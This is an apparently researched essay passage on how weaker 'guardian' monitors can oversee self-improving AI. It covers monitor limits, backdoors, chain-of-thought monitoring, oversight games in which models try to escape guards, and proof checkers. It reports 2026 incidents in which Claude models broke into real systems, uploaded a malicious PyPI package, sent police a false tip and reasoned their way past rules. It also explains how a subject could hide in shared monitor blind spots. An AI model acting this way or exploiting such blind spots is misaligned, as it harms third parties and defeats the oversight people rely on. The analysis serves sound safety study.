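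But false alarms tend to cluster. A guardian that wrongly flags a harmless project will probably keep flagging it all day, so that project will pass the ten-alarm mark too. Anthropic doesn't use its hacking classifiers or its action-blocking classifier in security tests, where all the incidents happened, because they flag so much of what goes on there. Requiring agreement between different detectors can help only if they don't make the same mistakes.

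### Limits on any monitor

Yampolskiy argues that better detectors can't solve the problem, because neither people nor other AIs can reliably monitor advanced AI. He defines monitorability as the ability to predict, accurately and early enough to intervene, which advanced capabilities a system might show on any given input.

A guardian could miss some of an AI's abilities because they stay hidden until an input happens to bring them out, and nobody can try every input. The only way to find out what some complex systems will do is to run them step by step, an idea that Yampolskiy takes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A guardian that relied on a simplified model of the AI it was watching could therefore miss something important.

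A narrow system could also miss hidden flaws. Yampolskiy cites work by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors, which let someone with a secret key change a classifier's answer by slightly altering its input. Whoever trains the classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the classifier's code. A self-improving AI that helps to train its successors or its guardians could therefore plant one in them. Inspecting the finished network could not rule out a backdoor, so people would have to control the training itself.

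The general conclusion depends heavily on the definition, because predicting every capability in advance is much harder than a guardian's job. A guardian can be useful without predicting anything, for example by noticing within a minute that the subject has started to rent computers. Yampolskiy also says that emergent properties cannot be detected in advance "by definition", so this claim follows from the meaning he gives to "emergent". He accepts that narrow AI may be easier to monitor and that people may be able to predict some specific capabilities. His argument is strongest where a single unforeseen ability would let the subject escape, because noticing that ability afterwards would be too late.

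Mathematics sets a more exact limit. Yampolskiy mentions that van Leeuwen and Wiedermann asked whether an observer can always tell, by inspecting and monitoring a robot's program, that the robot will obey a given set of rules, and that they arrived at impossibility results. The classic result of this kind is Rice's theorem, from 1953, which concerns what a program does as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

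No guardian can always tell whether a program would ever start an unapproved training run. For any program P, we could build a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P finishes, starts an unapproved run. The new program breaks the rule if and only if P finishes, so a guardian that could always detect violations could also tell whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

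So no guardian can read every possible change to the subject's code and always judge correctly whether it will lead to a dangerous result. But the theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself, such as whether a change alters the log. It also doesn't prevent a guardian from finding out what a program does in the next hour, since the guardian can run it in isolation for an hour and watch. And it rules out only procedures that give a correct yes or no every time.

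A guardian can approve only the changes it can show to be harmless and refuse all others, including those it cannot classify. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the guardian doesn't have to decide every case. Many programming languages already use a checker that rejects any program it can't show to be free of certain errors, even if the program would have run correctly. For some properties, the self-improving AI could supply a formal proof that a change has the property, and a simple program could check the proof.

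A guardian that refuses every change it can't classify will also refuse harmless ones. Suppose the subject proposes 500 changes a day and the guardian can clear 90 per cent of them. Engineers have to review the other 50, and at two hours each, the company needs about a dozen full-time engineers. If the subject becomes ten times as fast, the company needs 125. The share the guardian can clear will probably fall as well, because the changes it can't classify are the original ones, which are the reason for running the subject at all. Overworked engineers may start to approve changes they haven't understood, and then the guardian's refusals no longer protect anyone.

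Refusing everything that isn't on an approved list works better for some signals than for others. A guardian can easily do this with addresses, because a research project can manage with a short list. It is much harder to list every permissible idea for improving an AI. Changes that are harmless individually may also be dangerous together, and a guardian that approves each one separately would then miss the danger.

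### Monitoring written reasoning

Guardians would have less to classify if the AI they monitored explained what it was doing. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and another model can read it.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a weaker model could catch a stronger one cheating. They trained the stronger model on programming tasks, where it sometimes made the tests pass without solving the problem. The weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95 per cent of these cases when it could read the stronger model's reasoning and 60 per cent when it could read only the actions.

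Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got a less encouraging result in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

The tasks may explain the difference. Cheating on a programming test takes some planning, which the model did in writing, whereas following a hint takes almost none. Improving an AI would presumably take a lot of planning, so the OpenAI result seems more relevant to guardians. It will stay relevant only while models plan in words and their training doesn't teach them to write reasoning that merely looks harmless.

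The 2026 incidents tested the method on real misbehaviour. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic later ran the record of this incident through one of its offline monitors, which check transcripts after the event. The monitor combined Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, with a second filter.

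The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. It treated the activity as permitted because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

The reasoning had the opposite effect in the research model's incident, which the monitor flagged only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The actions and their results raised no alarm. Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real website, and the monitor flagged about half its actions during the attack. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and respond to an alarm from either run. That would probably have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce the false alarms of both runs.

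The Mythos 5 result suggests that narrowness may sometimes protect a guardian, because a detector that never reads the subject's explanations can't be misled by them. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the output of each step separately, without what had come before. These copies were much more likely than the original to take the output as evidence of a real system.

Claude's reasoning misled people as well. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The company withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from chosen points with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

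A guardian could look for biased reasoning directly, but it would again face the problem of rare events. Anthropic used language models to search its training records for episodes in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. It found this in about 2 to 3 per cent of episodes in the later stages of training its recent models, or at least 20,000 in every million. Most cases were mild. The most common type in Mythos 5's training was the model deciding that the tests wouldn't check something. A narrower search, for episodes in which Mythos 5 excused bad behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation, still matched about 0.025 per cent of episodes, or 250 in a million. None was nearly as severe as the PyPI incident.

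### Who noticed the 2026 incidents, and when

None of these incidents involved self-improvement, but they are still a useful test. The models were acting on outside systems, one of the more visible signals, and Anthropic had a complete record of each run.

Anthropic took months to find the incidents in that record. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic began to review its own tests two days later. The review found three incidents, at least some of which dated from April. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything, so OpenAI's disclosure was in effect the first warning.

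That review covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access. To save time, the company used an AI agent to search them, and the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. It contained the fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and then tried eight times to abandon the task. A fault in the test software stopped it from quitting, and it went on to break into another organisation's machine. Even a very simple detector could have responded to the first failed attempt to quit.

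Some less serious cases took almost as long to come to light. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour, some of it on American government websites. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

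On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. Anthropic had told it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one of those pages was about the murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip's opening words, "I may have information regarding this case". A real witness might have written the same sentence, so a detector that read only the message would have had little reason to flag it. A detector that knew an AI was sending it would have needed only a rule against submitting forms.

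According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't mention forms in general. Lists of known dangers usually have gaps like this, and the model didn't need to be clever to act in a way the list had missed.

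The company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it. The police say Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), but Anthropic says it was 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The police had not noticed the tip either. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it. Nobody had forwarded it to them. If a spam filter marked it, a very narrow system prevented the harm on the first day. But the filter didn't recognise that an AI had written the message, so nobody learned that the model was misbehaving.

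Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the October cases in the company's own tests, but those tests again used known patterns. Meanwhile, Bot Mutiny reports that the company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. As a result, it has had to move some public tests offline and has stopped running others.

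## How much weaker than its subject can a guardian be?

The program that marked Claude's false tip as spam was probably far simpler than Claude, yet the tip never reached a detective. Anthropic's offline monitor used a model much closer to Claude Mythos 5 in ability, but it failed to flag about 99 per cent of what Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident. Ability alone evidently doesn't make a good guardian. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a guardian is either too dim to see through its subject or too clever to trust, which assumes that the gap in ability matters a great deal. Researchers in scalable oversight, who study how weaker overseers can supervise stronger AI systems, have begun to measure how much it matters.

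### Rating guards against escape artists

In 2023, OpenAI researchers ran an early experiment on teaching rather than guarding. They further trained a model at roughly the level of GPT-4 on the answers of a much weaker one, at the level of GPT-2, mistakes included. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the strong model did more than copy its teacher, recovering a substantial part of the performance gap between the two. Later work found that this effect can collapse if the weak model supplies too many examples. The strong model also had no reason to deceive anyone, whereas a guardian has to cope with a subject that might try to.

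Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models compete in games where a Guard tries to stop an opponent, the Houdini, from slipping past it. They recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Every model received one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. If D is the Houdini's rating minus the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

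1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Evenly matched players each win half the time. A Guard 400 points weaker wins one game in eleven, and one 800 points weaker wins about one in a hundred.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected the relationship to have three stretches. Below a certain level of general ability, a model would play very badly, and a little more ability wouldn't help. Above that level, its rating would rise steadily with its general ability. Once it played as well as possible, more general ability would no longer raise its rating.

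The last stretch is the most promising for weak guardians, as a simple counting game shows. Two players take turns to raise a count by one, two, three or four, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says "16" is certain to win, because the opponent can only reach a number from 17 to 20. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning numbers, so a child who knows them and goes first can start with "1" and be certain to beat a superintelligence.

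Engels and colleagues also studied four games that are closer to real oversight. They used the fitted ratings to calculate how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability, if the Guard could work through AIs of intermediate ability where that helped.

| Game | How the Houdini wins | Guard's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | It is the secret killer in a group with five villagers, and survives their votes | 13.5% |
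| Debate | It persuades a judge to choose the wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | It hides a flaw in a program that passes its tests and the Guard's review | 10.0% |
| Wargames | It plays an AI that escapes from a fictional company within five simulated months | 9.4% |

The rate for Debate looks much better than the others, but the judge chooses between only two answers, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

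The ratings also showed that the Guard benefited more from general ability than the Houdini did in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Debate and Wargames, a more capable Houdini did hardly any better than a less capable one. In Backdoor Code the Houdini benefited more, because smarter models succeeded more often in writing a flaw that worked, although they were no better at hiding a working flaw from the Guard.

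The exact percentages deserve little trust. In the games of Backdoor Code the models played, even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10 per cent figure seems to apply to players beyond the range tested. The Houdinis deceived because researchers had prompted them to, and the flaws they tried to hide were often obvious to people. In Wargames, another language model judged whether the AI had escaped, so winning was very different from actually escaping. The games are better evidence that a capability gap hurts the Guard more in some tasks than in others. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight that favour the Guard from the start and in which extra ability helps the Guard more than the Houdini.

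All the Guards were general language models, so the study didn't test narrow guardians. In its method, the result of a game depends on the two players' ratings in that game, and general ability matters only because it usually raises those ratings. This suggests that a narrow guardian, like Deep Blue at chess, could have far less general ability than its subject and still beat it by being better at the one thing it checks, as long as the subject can't win by doing something else.

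### Weak judges and strong critics

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a weak judge can make use of a stronger AI's help. A strong model solved a coding problem or a logic puzzle, a critic of the same strength assessed the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the pair with the widest gap in ability, the strong model could solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles on its own and the judge 12.5 per cent. The judge still scored 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when it read the critic's assessment than when it read only the strong model's defence of its own answer.

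Critics helped in three of the five pairs. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a law, but their explanation is plausible. A judge that can't solve a puzzle may still be able to check a specific objection, such as that the proposed rule gives the wrong result on the second example. But the judge needs a critic willing to point out faults, and in a takeoff the only AI strong enough for that role might be another copy of the subject.

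*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped AI judges less than it helped people. The human judges, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic, had to say which of two statements was true. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, still not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Among the weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Guardians that have to respond within a minute can't wait for a person to read a debate, so the results for AI judges are the relevant ones.

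Monitors may also fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, takes the case of an assistant that sometimes shows one customer another customer's data. Xu uses a standard result to set a ceiling on the accuracy of any monitor that reads a single record of what the assistant did, where accuracy is the average of the share of leaks it catches and the share of harmless records it lets through:

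accuracy ≤ ½ + ½V

V measures how different leaks and harmless records look. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if they can always be told apart. If V is 0.2, no monitor can be more than 60 per cent accurate, however intelligent it is.

Xu then tested nine language models on leaks that were easy to spot, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. V was 1, and a 20-line program that checked whether each value was of the right kind scored 100 per cent. The language models averaged 60.9 per cent, and the more capable ones did no better, though nine models may be too few to show a difference. Telling them what to check raised their average to 83.8 per cent. Today's models are well ahead of the best of the nine, and might do better than these did without the hint.

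When the leaked value was of the right kind, a single record contained no evidence of the leak. Running the same request again with the other customers' data changed, then comparing the two answers, gave 90 per cent accuracy. Models asked only to imagine the second run did no better than chance. A weak guardian that can rerun the subject's work may therefore do better than a strong one that can only read a record of it.

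None of these experiments involved a subject that was rewriting itself. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 review of the field, leaves it to future work to test whether oversight stays effective after an AI changes how it improves itself.

### A chain from people up to the superintelligence

Stuart Armstrong's chain of AIs rests on the idea that several small gaps in intelligence might be manageable even if one large gap is too much for a guardian. *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008) proposed that the AI should help check its own trustworthiness, along with a chain of "gradually lesser intelligences stretching back down to us". The AI at the top would work out what would follow from a particular moral system, and people would decide whether they liked the result. Armstrong thought this suited both sides, because people are hopeless at predicting such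 consequences but good at judging them. In the abstract of a talk, Armstrong said the approach reduced the hard problem of making an AI friendly to the "somewhat easier problem of trust".

*AGI Chaining*, by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, lists the ways Armstrong thought the chain might fail. If any AI in the chain turns out to be untrustworthy, people should collect diagnostic information and start from scratch. If the chain refuses to let people shut it down and can stop them, they can only negotiate. If a link breaks without anyone noticing, "we're probably doomed". The method is also slow, because each AI has to be simple enough for the one below to understand. That would hold back a takeoff inside the project, but it would also put the project behind any rival that skipped the checks.

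Sotala and Yampolskiy point to the added work of making several AIs safe and to breaks in communication, a problem Armstrong acknowledged. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result about stacks of judges. If each judge sees only what the previous one passes on, later judges can never have more detailed information than earlier ones. So if the AI just below the top passes down only the word "trustworthy", the people at the bottom learn no more than that, however many AIs are in between. The result doesn't apply if each AI can examine the one above it directly and the people can inspect the whole record, but they wouldn't be able to understand the upper part of that record.

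Engels and colleagues calculated when such chains help. A chain works only if every link does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. Shorter steps make each link more reliable but add more links that can fail. The table applies their formula to two cases in which the AI at the top is 800 points above the first guardian in general ability, assuming each point of general ability adds a point to both game ratings. In the first case, guarding is much easier than escaping, so a Guard is rated 600 points above a Houdini of the same general ability. In the second, the Guard has no advantage.

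| Links in the chain | Success with a 600-point advantage | Success with no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

Four links nearly triple the chance of success with the advantage. Without it, each extra link lowers the chance, because the Guard is more likely to lose than win at each one. Engels and colleagues prove that a single link is the best choice in that case, though still a poor one. When the advantage is very large, the best number of links is about one for every 174 points of general ability.

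So Armstrong's chain can extend an advantage that guardians already have, but it can't create one. The success rates in the four games, most of them around 10 per cent, already include whatever a chain could add.

The calculation also assumes that the links are independent and that an AI that passes its check is fully trustworthy from then on. If the AIs all learned the same hidden fault from similar training, several links could fail together. Even a reliable chain eventually fails if it has to be extended indefinitely. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the "half-life" of control when any failure is permanent. If one check in ten fails and a new generation needs checking every month, the chance that people are still in control falls to half in less than seven months. If one in a hundred fails, that takes almost six years.

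### What a proof checker can guard

The best evidence that a very weak guardian can check a very strong subject comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude's help, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. No one could have read it all carefully in a lifetime, but the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

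A proof checker checks a proof one step at a time. If earlier steps have established "A" and "if A then B", it accepts "B". If a step doesn't follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules, it rejects the proof. It never has to find a step itself or understand why anyone would take it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independently written checker checked the entire proof in about 28 minutes.

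The Lean and Mathlib communities based their certificate on four tests:

- The statement had to be right. Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics, already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- The code had to compile without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
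- The code had to prove that statement and not some easier one that resembled it. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step had to be valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The checkers read an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original couldn't interfere with them. Two of them also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. These precautions would suit a guardian whose subject might attack it.

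A proof checker is narrow, fast and sub-critical, and it has no goals. It can check a proof it couldn't have found. It rejects any step that breaks the rules, however clever, so the sceptics' premise that a guardian must understand its subject's tricks fails here. A superintelligence couldn't get an invalid proof accepted just by being better at mathematics, though it could still exploit a bug in the checker or tamper with the computer it runs on.

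People still have to do some of the checking, but far less. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, but several people had to make sure that one short statement expressed what mathematicians meant by it. If they had got that wrong, the checker would have certified a valid proof of a different claim.

Exact checks can also work without a full proof. Suppose the subject reports C as the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. AI training performs this kind of multiplication constantly. A guardian can choose a random column r of zeros and ones, multiply it first by B and then by A, and see whether the result matches C times r. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that a wrong C passes this test at most half the time, so it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty independent tests. If the tables have 10,000 rows and columns, all twenty tests together take less than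 a hundredth of the work of the ordinary multiplication.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the same principle to a person questioning a more capable language model. The person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. The limit has to hold whatever the model's earlier answers were, since they may influence which questions come next. This is harder to ensure than with tables of numbers, where the guardian picks r at random and the subject can't predict it.

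### Stating that a change is safe

A guardian could use a proof checker on every change to the subject if "this change is safe" had a formal statement, as the Riemann hypothesis does, but nobody has written one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, says a guarantee of safety needs a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, and a verifier that checks a proof connecting the two. Lean shows how good the verifier can be, but the specification and the world model are much further from ready.

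The specification has to turn a word such as "harm" into mathematics. An exact rule against any action that leads to a death would stop an AI from helping to design cars. A rule that allowed acceptable risks would need numbers for every kind of risk, and people disagree about those numbers. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it might be impossible to verify that a change to an AI preserves a goal such as respecting human values. They still recommend trying, because they see no other way to be highly confident that a system is safe.

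The model has to be accurate as well as consistent. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure but attackers later broke. The proofs were correct, but their assumptions didn't match how people had built the systems. A model of a self-improving AI would have to cover much more, including how an engineer might react to a persuasive message.

The subject is hard to describe in a useful way. If it is a neural network, a round of training may change billions of numbers, and the new version contains no explanation of what the changes are for. A proof would have to derive the network's behaviour from those numbers in every situation the specification covers. Researchers have done this for small networks and limited properties, for example by proving that slight changes to an image won't alter how a network classifies it.

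Narrower statements can already be proved. According to the Lean project's website, Amazon uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, its system for deciding who may do what with a company's data. The proofs apply to a model of Cedar written in Lean, and engineers test the real software against that model. A company could do the same for the parts of a guardian system that must not fail, such as the log, the rule that combines the alarms and the software behind the switch. It could also require a proof that a change gives the subject no new access to the network. Such proofs would make the subject's containment more reliable, but they wouldn't show whether the subject was becoming dangerous.

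Another difficulty is that a proof about one version of a self-improving AI may not apply to the next. An old answer is to build a proof requirement into the AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite serves its goals. The AI could also be required to prove that each new version would keep the same requirement. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general method can guarantee this. Certifying each version doesn't guarantee that safety will last, and if the check comes after the change, the new version will be acting before it has been checked.

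That argument is strongest against a guarantee covering all future versions. A company needs only a weaker guarantee if it keeps each new version switched off until the checker has accepted a proof about that version, and if the checker is outside the subject and doesn't change. The company would then have to accept that the subject stops improving whenever no proof can be found.

Writing formal proofs used to be a large part of the obstacle because it took experts years. The Riemann proof suggests that AI can increasingly do that work, even when the proofs are enormously long. People would still have to write the statement to be proved, and they couldn't safely leave that to the subject.

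### A capable guardian without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a guardian for questions that nobody can state exactly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world but have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would develop theories that account for the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Its developers would train it to explain what it observes rather than to imitate or please people.

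To use it as a guardian, a company would describe each action the subject was about to take and ask how likely it was to cause serious harm. The company's software would block any action whose probability of harm was above a set limit. The system would weigh several theories instead of relying on the likeliest one. Suppose it gives a 90 per cent probability to a theory on which a change is harmless, 9 per cent to one on which the change has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and 1 per cent to one on which that chance is 50 per cent. The overall risk is about 0.6 per cent, so a limit of one in a thousand would block the change even though it is harmless on the likeliest theory.

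The proposal's answer to the dilemma is that a guardian must be clever enough to understand its subject's tricks but need not want anything. The guardian still couldn't be weak, however. In June 2025, when he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is developing the idea, Bengio said that the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it controls. Somebody would therefore have to spend as much on the guardian as companies spend on their best models, and keep doing so as the subject improved.

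It is also uncertain whether a very capable predictor would stay free of goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy raised this problem in 2015 for "oracle" AIs, which would only answer questions. More computing power would help an oracle that aims to answer accurately, so it might slant its answers to get it. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this by never rewarding the system for the effects of its answers. That would remove the most obvious cause, but nobody has yet trained such a system at the scale of today's leading models to see whether goals appear anyway.

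A Scientist AI could work with the ordinary meaning of "serious harm", so people wouldn't have to formalise it. But they would lose the certainty of a proof and have trouble checking the AI's probabilities. If the AI put the weekly risk of a new training method at one in ten thousand, people would need hundreds of safe weeks to show that the true figure wasn't one in a hundred.

The owners might also turn the system into an agent. They would face the same pressure to do this as with other tools, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that converting an oracle would be relatively easy. Converting a Scientist AI might take only a short program that repeatedly queried it for the action most likely to achieve a goal and carried that action out. A proof checker doesn't carry this risk, because it has no knowledge of the world for such a program to use.

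## Do many guardians protect better than one?

A company that can't build one guardian strong enough for its subject might install twenty weak ones. Suppose each catches only 30 per cent of dangerous events. If their errors are independent, so that one guardian's miss doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all twenty miss the same event is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 per cent. Together they would do slightly better than a single guardian that catches 99.9 per cent of dangerous events.

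### Shared blind spots and false alarms

That result depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose that 10 per cent of dangerous events fall in a blind spot that all the guardians share, for instance because none of them reads the file in which such events leave a trace. Each guardian still catches 30 per cent of all events, which means a third of those outside the blind spot. If s is the size of the blind spot, d the detection rate and n the number of guardians, the share of events that get through is

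s + (1 − s) × (1 − d/(1 − s))ⁿ

Adding guardians shrinks the second term but not the first. Eleven guardians let about 11 per cent of the events through, twenty let through just over 10 per cent, and a million would still let through 10 per cent. These figures assume that dangerous events arise at random. A subject that found the blind spot could avoid detection entirely by keeping all its dangerous actions there.

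More guardians also raise more false alarms. If one alarm is enough to trigger a response, twenty independent guardians that each flag 0.1 per cent of harmless events will together flag about 2 per cent. In a project with a million actions a day, that is about 20,000 false alarms. The company can reduce false alarms by responding only when several guardians flag the same event, but it will then miss more dangerous events.

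| Alarms required, out of 20 guardians | Dangerous events missed | False alarms per million harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | about 20,000 |
| 2 | 0.8% | about 190 |
| 3 | 3.5% | about 1 |
| 11 (a majority) | 98% | practically none |

Requiring alarms from at least three of the twenty weak guardians looks like an excellent rule, since together they would catch more than 96 per cent of dangerous events and raise about one false alarm a day. A majority vote would make them nearly useless, because a typical dangerous event sets off only six.

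These figures assume that false alarms are independent too. If all twenty guardians flag the same 500 harmless actions in every million, perhaps because engineers are testing the off switch, every rule in the table produces at least those 500 false alarms.

### Repeating a check and covering more ground

A company can add guardians that repeat an existing check or guardians that cover a new domain. Repeating a check protects against crashes, random noise and mistakes that only one guardian makes. Covering a new domain means monitoring dangers that nobody was watching for, but it adds no backup in the old domains.

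The four detectors in the research cluster described earlier mostly cover different domains. If the network monitor misses a copy of the AI leaving the building, the chip counter won't catch it. If each detector catches 90 per cent of the dangers in its own domain, together they catch 90 per cent overall. They would catch 99.99 per cent only if each checked for every danger and they erred independently.

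Several narrow detectors can also miss a danger that no single domain reveals. Suppose the subject adds a feature that lets test runs keep what they have learned. The code auditor passes the change because it has an approved purpose and doesn't affect the sensors. The subject then runs its usual number of tests on its usual chips, so the chip counter and the network monitor find nothing odd. The pace detector scores only official new versions, and there haven't been any. After a week the test copies are far more capable than anything the company has examined, and all four detectors still report "normal". A fifth detector that read all the data might notice, but it would have to understand how the parts of AI research fit together, so it would be much less narrow than the others.

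Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to "defence in depth", the strategy of stacking several imperfect safety methods. If all the methods fail under the same conditions, stacking them adds no protection. Dung and Mai compare seven AI safety methods against seven ways such methods can fail, to see how far the failures overlap.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

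In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write their own version of a missile-defence program without talking to one another. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the programmers. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Guardians that all worked from one written definition of dangerous self-improvement could fail together for the same reason.

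Groups of programs still failed less often than single programs. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and used the majority output in each case. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. If the failures had been independent, groups would have averaged less than one failure each.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which covered 224 programming problems and twelve models. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent. That was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure was below 30 per cent when one model wrote all the programs. Using different models helped much more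 than using different programming languages or instructions.

Giving copies of one model different jobs doesn't make them independent either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one AI writes, a second defends and a third tests. If all three are the same kind of model, they may all miss the same flaw.

Better models may make matters worse. Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much they agree beyond that:

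similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on about 81 per cent of answers by chance. If they actually agree on 90.5 per cent, their similarity score is 0.5, because 90.5 is halfway between 81 and 100. Across 130 models, the more capable ones were more similar to each other, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, a company that replaces its guardians with more capable ones will gain less from having many of them.

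Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. One Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate. A guardian might likewise be too lenient towards an AI from its own model family. However, the similarity scores came from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from monitoring an AI as it does research.

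*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in a larger set of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

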